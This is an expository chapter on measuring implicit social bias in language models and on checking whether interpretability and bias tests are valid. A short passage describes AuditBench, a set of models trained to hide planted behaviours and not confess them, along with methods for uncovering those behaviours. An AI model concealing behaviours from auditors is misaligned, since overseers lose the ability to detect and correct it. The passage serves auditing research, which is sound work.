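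## Testing for social bias that a network does not state

"Implicit bias" can also mean social bias that a network does not state. The tests for it derive from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists designed for people in 1998, and they share some of its problems.

### What the human test times

In an IAT about gender and careers, the participant uses two keys to sort words that appear on a screen. In one round, male names share a key with career words, and female names share the other with family words. In another round, the career and family words switch keys. The usual score is the difference between the average response times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of the participant's times. Someone who averages 700 milliseconds per word in the first round and 800 in the second, with a standard deviation of 250, scores 0.4.

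The test measures only speed. Concluding from speed that someone associates men with careers takes one inference, and calling that association an unconscious attitude takes another. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe a rival interpretation that has gained support over the last decade. On this view, people learn which things tend to occur together around them, whatever they believe. Someone who grew up among male managers could then get a high score without having any opinion about who should manage.

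Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, goes further and finds no evidence that the IAT measures anything implicit. Psychologists also disagree about whether it predicts behaviour. Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, conclude that it predicts behaviour weakly and adds negligible predictive power beyond self-reports. In *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, IAT scores had a tiny average correlation of 0.079 with 250 outcome measures, though the correlation was statistically reliable for 59.6% of them. If scores and outcomes follow normal distributions, someone above the median on the IAT has a 52.5% chance of being above the median on the outcome.

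In the IAT's defence, *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* found that IATs about race and hair added some predictive power to explicit questions, with a standardised coefficient of 0.12. The review *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* reports defenders' argument that statistically small effects can have large social consequences. It also says that a person's score isn't very stable from one test to the next, so the IAT shouldn't be used to label individuals. These positions are compatible, since an effect that barely helps predict one manager's decisions could still matter across a million hiring decisions.

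### What "implicit" can mean for a network

A language model has no comparable reaction time. It normally passes every word through the same layers, so it writes "Ben" after "office" no faster than after "wedding". An indirect test also does not reveal whether a model is conscious of anything, as Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out about their own method in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*.

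A tester can observe implicit social bias as a gap between what a model says about a group when asked directly and what it associates with the group, or decides about its members, when asked for something else. A claim of such bias therefore needs both measurements, on the same model and about the same groups. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagrees with statements such as "women are bad at managing people" but picks Ben over Julia to run a management workshop.

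The biography network can't state a view. Its lower recognition rate for female surgeons is a bias, but calling it implicit adds nothing.

### Associations between word vectors

Before researchers could question language models in prompts, they looked for associations in word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, which replaces reaction times with cosines between vectors. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a word $w$ and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, the association is

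$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size compares two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose $X$ contains "engineer" and "programmer", $Y$ contains "nurse" and "teacher", and the cosines (invented here) are as follows:

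| Word | Average cosine with "he" and "man" | Average cosine with "she" and "woman" | Association $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| programmer | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| nurse | 0.18 | 0.32 | −0.14 |
| teacher | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.02 |

The averages for the two sets are 0.10 and −0.08, and the standard deviation of the four associations is about 0.10, so $d$ is about 0.18/0.10, or 1.79 using unrounded values. The highest possible value is 2. Because $d$ measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how strong the associations are, it would still be 1.79 if every association in the last column were a tenth as large.

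To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the tester divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed. Four words allow only six divisions, so even this nearly maximal effect has a p-value of 1/6. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 divisions.

The test found human-like associations in common word vectors. For example, *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that words such as "brother" and "father" were closer to science words than their female counterparts. However, *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the result mixes explicit and implicit bias. This seems right, because the vectors come from text in which some writers state their prejudices openly. The test doesn't measure stated views, so it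 can't show a gap between those views and the associations it finds.

### Associations in a model's answers

Bai and colleagues moved the test into a prompt, which also works for models whose vectors are secret. The prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" in random order and tells the model to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. If $N(s,\mathcal X)$ is the number of words from set $\mathcal X$ that the model gives to name $s$, the score is

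$$\frac{N(\text{Julia},\text{home})}{N(\text{Julia},\text{home})+N(\text{Julia},\text{work})}+\frac{N(\text{Ben},\text{work})}{N(\text{Ben},\text{home})+N(\text{Ben},\text{work})}-1$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. In a typical answer about school subjects, GPT-4 assigned five of the seven humanities to "girl" and five of the seven sciences to "boy", which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In a test on race, it assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black", for a score of 1.

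The formula can exaggerate bias when a model favours one name overall. Suppose there are seven words of each kind, and the model gives Julia one home word and Ben the other thirteen. The score is 1/1 + 7/13 − 1 = 0.54, although the model treated thirteen of the fourteen words alike. Apsel and Jones instead divide by the number of words in each category, which gives 1/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 0.14. The two scores are equal when each name gets half of the words.

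Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found stereotypical associations for 19. Yet GPT-4 had shown little or no bias on existing benchmarks. When a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, for instance, 98% of GPT-4's answers stated this.

A high score is not always a fault. Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want a model to score 0, since such a model might be unable to detect stereotypes. A model that moderates online comments, for example, has to know that people associate women with weddings. The word task can't distinguish knowing a stereotype from tending to act on it, so they added a test of the model's decisions.

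### Do associations predict decisions?

In the decision task, the model writes short profiles of two people, such as Julia and Ben, then assigns one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other a workshop on management. The score is the share of decisions that disadvantage the marginalised group, so an unbiased model scores 50%. Bai and colleagues again found significant effects for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The models refused about a fifth of the tasks. For the rest, the published test statistic (t = 36.25 for 26,529 decisions) implies that about 61% of decisions went against the marginalised group. This bias is clear, but much weaker than GPT-4's perfect sorting of positive and negative words might suggest.

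Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 both tasks in the same prompt to see whether associations predict decisions. An increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the chance of such a decision is 50% at a score of 0, it rises to 60% at 0.43 and 73% at 1.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-4 made the decision just after writing its word pairs. It could have copied the pattern from them, as it might from any example in a prompt. Bai and colleagues combined the tasks because psychologists compare associations and behaviour within one person, and a model has no separate individuals to compare. A stricter test would measure associations in one conversation and decisions in another, then check whether the two are correlated across many models or stereotypes.

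They also report that their prompt scores correlated with decisions more closely than word vectors did. But the vectors came from a separate OpenAI embedding model, so they may have been a poor guide to GPT-4.

The form of the decision also affects how much bias appears. GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues described one person at a time and asked for a yes or no. It approved of science for female students 91% of the time, compared with 100% for humanities. Bai and colleagues consider comparisons between two people the better diagnostic, in line with research on humans. For predicting how a model will behave in use, the better format is the one its users will need.

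### Race or colour?

Much of the evidence about race depends on the words "black" and "white", which are also colours. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the extra training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful output. They asked each version to pair "black" and "white" with negative, guilt-related and weapon words, and separately asked whether it agreed with such pairings.

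| Test | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a statement linking "black" to something negative | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Same pairing task, with a prefix saying that the words are colours | | 93.6% |
| Same pairing task, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | | 38.5% |

In the first two rows, alignment nearly eliminated the stated view and strengthened the association, which is the pattern expected of implicit bias, but the last two rows suggest another explanation. The aligned model gave almost the same answers when the prompt specified that the words were colours, and its answers with names went slightly against the stereotype.

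Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing task into a prompt asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The aligned model leaned towards colour, as it did for words labelled as colours. Replacing these activations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced stereotypical pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. They conclude that the model's safeguards don't activate because it doesn't represent the question as being about race.

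The intervention supports this explanation for the pairing task. But the smaller model agreed with 61.1% of the explicit statements, so the bias that was supposed to be hidden appeared openly in its answers. The explanation is less certain for the 70B model, which did show the gap.

Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. This standard is sensible for judging whether an answer could offend or mislead a reader, but it does not measure what the network associates with a group of people, because a network with associations only about colours would get the same score. Names are better for measuring those associations, though they can also indicate age or social class.

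### When the model has to choose

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, tried to make the two measurements more comparable by using the same sentence for both. In the implicit version, a model fills the gaps in a template such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family" with two of ten names, five from each group. In the explicit version, the groups are named and the model says how far it agrees with the stereotypical sentence. Zhao and colleagues call this self-reflection, although the model rates a standard sentence, not the particular answer that it gave before. The scores below are the lowest and highest shares of stereotypical answers among six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

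| Stereotype | Filling the gaps | Agreeing with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupation | 0.73–1.00 | 0.00–0.55 |
| Gender and career | 0.48–0.94 | 0.00–0.38 |
| Disability | 0.49–0.91 | 0.00–0.17 |
| Age | 0.45–0.86 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Gender and science | 0.43–0.79 | 0.00–0.14 |
| Race | 0.27–0.46 | 0.00–0.01 |

Part of the gap comes from the format. A model with no preference can answer "neutral" in the explicit version, which counts as unbiased, but in the implicit version it has to pick two names. Random picks would produce the stereotype 5/10 × 5/9 = 28% of the time, or 50% of the time if the model always picks one name from each group. The scores for race are no evidence of a stereotype against the 50% baseline, and only weak evidence for some models against the 28% baseline. The scores for occupation are well above both.

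A forced choice can exaggerate a slight preference. If a model gives "Ben" a probability of 51% and "Julia" 49%, and the tester always takes the most probable answer, as Sun and colleagues did, the model picks Ben every time. It would be better to record the probabilities, or to add "either" as an option and count how often the model uses it. However, a forced choice can't by itself explain why a model consistently chooses in the same direction, since a model with no preference would choose each option about equally often.

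The instructions may also encourage stereotyped answers. If someone receives a list of wedding and office words with the names Julia and Ben, the obvious way to sort them is by convention. Researchers could measure how much this affects the score by telling the model that any assignment is acceptable. The occupation tests have a further problem. Zhao and colleagues chose the occupations using American statistics on which jobs are held mostly by men or mostly by women. A model that matches jobs to men and women in the same way describes the workforce accurately, even if choosing between applicants on that basis would be unfair.

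Zhao and colleagues also trained two small Llama models on examples of harmless answers. The models' agreement with stereotypes fell almost to zero, but they filled gaps with stereotypes about as often as before. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, alignment increased stereotypical pairings. Across the studies, alignment changed stated views more reliably than associations, but the results differ on whether it made associations more stereotypical.

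### Matched applications

Tests on decisions avoid many of these problems. In a field experiment from the early 2000s, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under names typical of white or Black Americans and compared the responses. With a language model, a tester can submit the same résumé twice, changing only the name.

A test can signal race through dialect instead of a name. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and Standard American English, without mentioning race. They found that the models made less favourable decisions about speakers of African American English, including decisions about jobs and criminal verdicts. A second non-standard dialect is a useful control, because a model might judge speakers less favourably for any unfamiliar grammar.

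A matched test can measure both the gap in interview rates between two sets of names and the share of decisions that change with the name. If changing the name alters the decision for 20 of 100 résumés, 10 in each direction, the gap is zero even though the name affected a fifth of the decisions. The tester should also submit some résumés twice without changing anything, since a model that samples its answers will sometimes give different decisions for identical résumés.

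Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used matched résumés to test how much the results depend on the surrounding prompt. They told each model not to discriminate, using four different wordings. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. For Mistral Small 24B, the company details raised the racial gap from 2 points to 11.

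Every model with a gap favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Bai and colleagues found the opposite racial pattern in GPT-4, which tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. The studies tested different models and different decisions. A model could follow a stereotype when assigning two people to two jobs and still favour Black applicants when deciding whether to interview one. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the company's language about diversity caused the preference for Black and female candidates, but the preference persisted after they deleted those phrases.

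These models also gave reasons for some decisions. With its reasoning switched on, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interview 10–11 percentage points more often in one setting. For 63 résumés, changing the name or gender reversed the decision, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. This is better evidence of unstated bias than a word task, because the stated reasons and the decision concern the same candidate. But it doesn't show that the reasons were invented. In a borderline case, the model may list genuine strengths and weaknesses while the name determines the decision.

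### Removing the group from the activations

A tester who can see inside the network can also ask whether it encodes the candidate's group and whether the decision depends on that. A probe answers the first part. For the second, Karvonen and Marks used a form of erasure on four open models. They used difference-in-means on a separate set of artificial prompts to find a direction $u$ for race and another for gender, each rescaled to length 1. They then moved every activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the groups along that direction:

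$$v' = v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

If men average 2 along the gender direction and women 6, the midpoint is 4, so résumés at 1.5 and 5.5 both move to 4. Setting both to zero would also remove the difference, but neither group normally has values near zero. In early trials, this cruder edit badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

The edit reduced every gap to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1. A model that rejected everyone would also have no gap, so the side effects matter. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on the general knowledge benchmark MMLU fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the Gemma-3 models.

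Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges differ in more than race, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models inferred race. But intervening on directions found from other prompts that stated race explicitly also reduced the gap, so race is probably part of the explanation. An earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan was less successful. Karvonen and Marks report that it reduced racial bias in two smaller models by about half and worked poorly when the prompt template changed.

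This study reduced bias by removing race from the activations, while Sun and colleagues reduced it by adding race. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. A name on a résumé already signals race, and removing that signal leaves the model no basis for favouring one race. In the pairing task, the model treats "black" as a colour, and adding race probably triggers what it learned in training about avoiding racial stereotypes. A change in the output after either edit shows that the model responds to information about race, but only the removal test shows that its ordinary decisions depended on that information.

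### Reasoning before answering

Apsel and Jones repeated Bai and colleagues' word task, with and without reasoning, on the 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias:

| Model family | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The figures for Claude are the most informative, because they come from one model with its reasoning switched off and on. The GPT row compares two models, which may differ in ways besides reasoning. For Llama, the researchers could only ask the model to think step by step.

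Across all the models, reasoning reduced the score significantly on ten of the 15 topics. The largest reduction was for race and guilt. Reasoning barely reduced the score for skin tone or body weight, where the test uses words such as "dark" and "thin" that often describe things other than people.

Apsel and Jones then tested words without any social meaning. "Cause" is neutral in itself but often occurs with bad things, such as damage, while "restore" often occurs with good ones. The models associated words like "cause" with negative terms and words like "restore" with positive ones, and reasoning made no significant difference. The comparison used only eight such words, so it could have missed a small effect, but the result counts against the idea that reasoning weakens all learned associations.

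They suggest that reasoning brings in the values that a model learned in alignment. Reasoning might instead let the model recognise a test of bias. Both explanations predict a reduction for well-known stereotypes and none for "cause" and "restore". Reading the models' reasoning might help to distinguish between the two explanations. If a model mentions the IAT and then alternates the names, its low score is weak evidence of what it would do with a real application.

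A model's bias score can also rise because it recognizes the test. Many of the word lists come from published IATs, so its training data may include the typical results, which it could then reproduce. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by having a language model generate new words. Testing realistic decisions is a stronger safeguard, although the effect of reasoning is less reassuring in those tests. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, reasoning removed the gaps that one company's description had caused, but the gaps returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

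### Which results would support a claim

No single test establishes an implicit social bias, but some combinations of results would:

| Stated views | Matched decisions | After removing the group from the activations | Best-supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | No gap | No change | The model doesn't use group membership in this decision, whatever its word associations |
| Unbiased | Consistent gap | Gap closes, other decisions stay the same | Implicit social bias in this kind of decision |
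| Unbiased | Consistent gap | Gap remains | Unequal treatment with an unknown cause, or an incomplete edit |
| Unbiased | Gap changes direction with the wording | Gap closes | The model uses group membership, but has no stable preference |
| Biased | Consistent gap | Gap closes | Explicit bias |

The table has no column for word associations because they can't change the verdict. They are easy to measure and useful for deciding where to look for bias. But a model might associate "black" with negative words and still prefer Black applicants, and when associations and decisions conflict like this, the decisions should count for more.

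Prompt wording is the hardest part of these tests to deal with. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 15 points for particular combinations of model, context and instruction, larger than any of their averages. Most of these studies average over many prompts, but an employer will use only one. Testers should therefore state which decision and what range of prompts their claim covers, and report how much the gap varies within that range.

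A tester might claim that a hiring model selects men for interviews at a rate at least 3 percentage points higher than equally qualified women, averaged over 50 prompts from real employers, although it generates text saying that gender should not matter. An average gap of less than 1 point would refute this claim if the estimate is precise enough. If changing the name on a résumé changes one decision in ten, the tester needs about 3,800 independent pairs of résumés to estimate the gap to within 1 point.

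## Checking the tests themselves

The most direct way to check whether a test detects what it is supposed to detect is to run it on a network for which researchers already know the answer. Precise results don't establish this, since a test that uses thousands of résumés can estimate a hiring gap precisely and still measure the wrong thing.

### Planted answers

Tracr, a tool from 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program computes what share of the letters so far are "x", so given the input x, a, x, b, the network outputs 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The researcher knows which component performs each step, and so knows the network's circuit, which is the set of components and connections that produces its behaviour. A good method for finding circuits should recover this circuit.

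However, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled networks are an unrealistic test because most of their weights and activations are zero, unlike those of trained networks. They therefore trained new networks to contain the same circuits. During training, they made matching interchange interventions in each new network and its compiled counterpart, and penalised any difference between the outputs.

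Swaps inside the circuit can miss active components outside it. Suppose the planned circuit computes $3x+2$, and two spare components add $5x$ and $-5x$. These cancel out, so the network gives the right answers and passes every swap within the circuit. But copying only the first spare component's value from a run with $x=4$ into a run with $x=1$ changes the output from 5 to 20. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped components outside the circuit and penalised any effect on the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap always gave the right result on validation data.

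Even then, setting components outside the planted circuits to zero affected some outputs. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

They used the networks to compare five methods, scoring each by how well it ranked connections inside the circuit above those outside it. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison on a few tasks hadn't shown a significant difference.

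The way the circuits were planted may have influenced this result. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which were very small in these networks, possibly because training continued until every swap succeeded. However, one other gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find circuits in such small networks won't give faithful results in large ones, but that doesn't follow if subnetwork probing failed because the gradients were unusually small.

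Researchers can also use planted features to check a score. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from known directions and measures how well a sparse autoencoder recovers them. One of its measures, uniqueness, penalizes duplicates. If ten learned features have only four different best matches among the true ones, their uniqueness is 0.4.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used such data to audit several SAEBench scores. One score, spurious correlation removal, starts with a probe trained on deliberately biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. It measures how much of the probe's bias disappears when the researcher removes the autoencoder's gender features. With many features removed, autoencoders that had recovered the true features better scored lower. On a real language model, the score also fell as the autoencoders trained, so it is a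 poor measure of quality when many features are removed.

Researchers plant behaviours as well as mechanisms. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 language models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them. An AI agent tries to uncover each behaviour with various tools. Its success varied greatly with the training method, and models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent.

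A test for uncovering a planted behaviour is informative only if the model has that behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models using thresholds fixed in advance. Each model had to show its documented behaviour on more than 50% of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its lead over a control model had to exceed 20 points. Seven models passed, and the paper's method for uncovering behaviours worked on all seven.

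Leaving out the other six was reasonable, since missing a behaviour that a model hardly shows doesn't count against a method. But seven successes out of seven show only that the success rate on such models is probably above 65%, and the screening kept the models with the clearest behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. A tester who relies on planted cases should at least plant the same property in several ways and check that the error rates stay similar.

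### Agreement between tests

For natural networks, researchers can check whether different tests of a property agree with each other more than with tests of other properties. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea from Campbell and Fiske. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, and correlated the models' rankings.

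Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly, so a model's high rank on one bias benchmark may be a poor guide to its rank on another. Benchmarks for different capabilities had the opposite problem of correlating too strongly. For example, rankings on reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Sometimes benchmarks with the same format correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept, much as the activity wheel gave similar scores for hunger and thirst.

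BBQ is a set of questions about people from different social groups. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, possibly because a model must understand the questions to answer them correctly. A model that understands them better can therefore score higher without being less biased. This is a practical problem because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score in recent commercial model releases, according to Desai and colleagues.

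The choice of models also affects these correlations. Among children aged 2 to 12, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. Similarly, the open models in this study range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at most things. Comparing models of similar size would give a stricter test of whether reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure different abilities.

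Chanin found a similar dependence with autoencoders. Rankings by different scores had a correlation of 0.44 when the autoencoders were deliberately very different, but only 0.08 when they were four variants of a single design, and developers usually compare similar designs. Two versions of the same test, with probes limited to one feature in one version and ten in the other, even had a correlation of −0.4.

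### Chance findings

Even an accurate test can give mostly false positives if few of the candidates have the property. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, of which 5%, or 50, encode gender. A test gives the right verdict for 90% of the units that encode gender and 90% of those that don't. It correctly flags 45 units, but it also flags 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of its 140 positives, or 32%, are real. In general, the real share of positives is

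$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)(1-t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of candidates with the property, $s$ the share of these that the test detects, and $t$ the share of the others that it correctly rejects. Planted networks can provide estimates of $s$ and $t$, but $\pi$ is usually unknown for a natural network.

One remedy is to repeat the test on held-out data. Retesting the 140 flagged units should leave about 40 real ones and 10 false ones, so about 81% of those left would be real. This assumes errors on the two tests are independent. A unit that tracks occupation may look like a gender unit on the new biographies too, so the second test should also control for occupation.

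Another remedy is to correct for the number of candidates. Testing 1,000 units at the 5% level produces about 50 false positives even if none of the units encodes gender. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false positive below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of candidates, which gives 0.00005 here. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. Both work only if the researcher counts every layer, probe and prompt tried, including those that produced no positive result. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents a similar error, because a researcher who has seen the scores can usually choose a threshold that the favoured units pass.

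In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without a correction, a standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports something similar in BERT with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05), and a probe did better than chance. Correcting for the number of directions tested should remove the correlations, but the probe still does better than chance because random layers preserve information about the words.

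The paper therefore turns the untrained-network baseline into a significance test. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks and counts the number $m$ that score at least as well as the trained one:

$$p=\frac{1+m}{B+1}$$

With 100 randomised networks, the trained network passes at the 5% level if at most four of them do as well or better, since (4 + 1)/(100 + 1) is just under 0.05. On film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised networks.

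A third experiment used a small Pythia model to predict the coordinates of places from their names. A linear probe explained about 45% of the variance before any layer had processed the names, and about 38% after randomised layers. The trained model's last layers beat the randomised layers by about 25 standard deviations of the randomised scores, although the paper describes the improvement as slight. Scores from randomised networks vary so little that even a small gain can be highly significant, so researchers should report the size of the gain as well.

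This test is hard to combine with the Bonferroni correction. With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, and reaching 0.00005 would take 19,999 randomised networks. Comparing the trained network's best-scoring unit with the best-scoring unit in each randomised network takes less computation. Each best score then comes from the same number of candidates, so having many candidates doesn't favour the trained network.

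### Several explanations for one network

Even a finding that is not due to chance may be only one of many that fit the evidence equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, the units of each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in 535.8 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

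Starting from an algorithm didn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

In further experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two units to five. The median fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, but no network had only one interpretation. These were toy networks, but the last few layers alone of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. The counts are also generous, because two explanations count as incompatible even if they differ only in which units carry out the same algorithm.

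*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which units A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting only one unit to 0 never changes the output, so a researcher who tries only these ablations could report either A alone or B alone as the mechanism. But if the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. An explanation that includes only B predicts 0, so this intervention refutes it. Setting B to 1 likewise refutes the explanation that includes only A.

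More varied interventions can therefore rule out some explanations, but the 159 perfect mappings show that more than one can remain. The paper recommends reporting all the remaining explanations, which is enough to support many claims. For example, if gender affects the prediction in every remaining explanation of the biography network, the claim that it does so is supported even if the explanations differ on which units are responsible.

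### Stability and the five-part framework

Barez and colleagues propose three measures of whether a finding holds under changes that shouldn't affect it. One of these, cross-seed agreement, is the average similarity between the features or circuits found with each pair of seeds. If three runs have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, agreement is 0.7. This score needs a baseline, because even random sets of features show some agreement when each feature is matched with a similar one from another run.

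Sensitivity to settings is the gap between the highest and lowest result, divided by the average. Suppose a probe's accuracy is 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70 under three settings. The sensitivity of the accuracy is 0.10/0.76, or 0.13. If guessing from occupation gets 0.60, the probe's lead is 0.20, 0.18 and 0.10, and the sensitivity of the lead is 0.10/0.16, or 0.63. The sensitivity of the lead is the better figure to report because the claim depends on the lead.

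Paraphrase consistency concerns the effect $s$ of intervening on a component. For each input, the researcher computes

$$1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\mathbb E[s^2]}$$

over several wordings, then averages across inputs. If the intervention has the same effect for seven out of ten wordings and none for the other three, the score is 0.7. A tiny effect that never varies scores 1, so this measure also needs the size of the effect beside it.

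A test's random choices can add noise to its scores. Chanin repeated several tests five times on the same autoencoder. A probe limited to five features had an average accuracy of 0.800, and two single scores would need to differ by 0.008 to be reliably different. Another test removes the 50 features most important to one probe and measures how much more this harms that probe than others. Its average score was 0.094, and two single scores would need to differ by 0.083, which is nearly as large as the average score.

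Chanin also trained the four variants of one design with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. On several of the others, a different variant did best with each seed, which would happen 38% of the time if the best variant were random.

Stability is one of five dimensions that Barez and colleagues recommend measuring together:

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measure |
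|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a method's importance scores match the effects of interventions | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified components explain | Share of inputs on which intervening on them has a noticeable effect |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives irrelevant changes | Agreement across seeds |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific | Loss of performance after ablation |
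| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people | Increase in correct predictions about the network |

Using all five measures makes it harder to publish only the flattering results. For example, a component might have a strong, stable effect on surgeons' biographies but none on the other 95% of biographies, and a completeness score would reveal this. The human measure guards against explanations that only sound convincing. If people predict the network's answers correctly 60% of the time without an explanation and 61% with it, the explanation has hardly helped.

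The scores still depend on the researcher's choices. Suppose a language model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces a layer's activations, and 8.0 when zeros replace them. Zeros raise the loss by 5.0, and the reconstruction avoids 4.8 of that increase, so it scores 96%. If the comparison uses average activations instead of zeros, and these give a loss of 4.0, the same reconstruction scores only 80%. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics aren't uniquely correct, that thresholds may be arbitrary and that measuring everything takes a lot of resources. A good result on all five also doesn't rule out a rival explanation that does equally well.

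### A reporting template

The template below adds these checks to the six parts of a test. It starts with the meaning of the claim, which determines what the other rows must contain.

| What to report | Concept | Skill | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Whether "represents" means carrying information or using it | The class of tasks and the permitted elicitation | A preference of the training procedure or an unstated social bias |
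| Test, fixed in advance | Layer, method, inputs, comparison, threshold and refuting result | Questions, prompts, number of attempts, score from guessing, threshold and refuting result | Decisions or conflicting cues, comparison, threshold and refuting result |
| Results on known cases | Networks with and without a planted mechanism | Networks with a locked skill and networks without the skill | Networks with and without a planted bias |
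| Everything tried | Units, layers and probes | Prompts and checkpoints | Names, cues and prompts |
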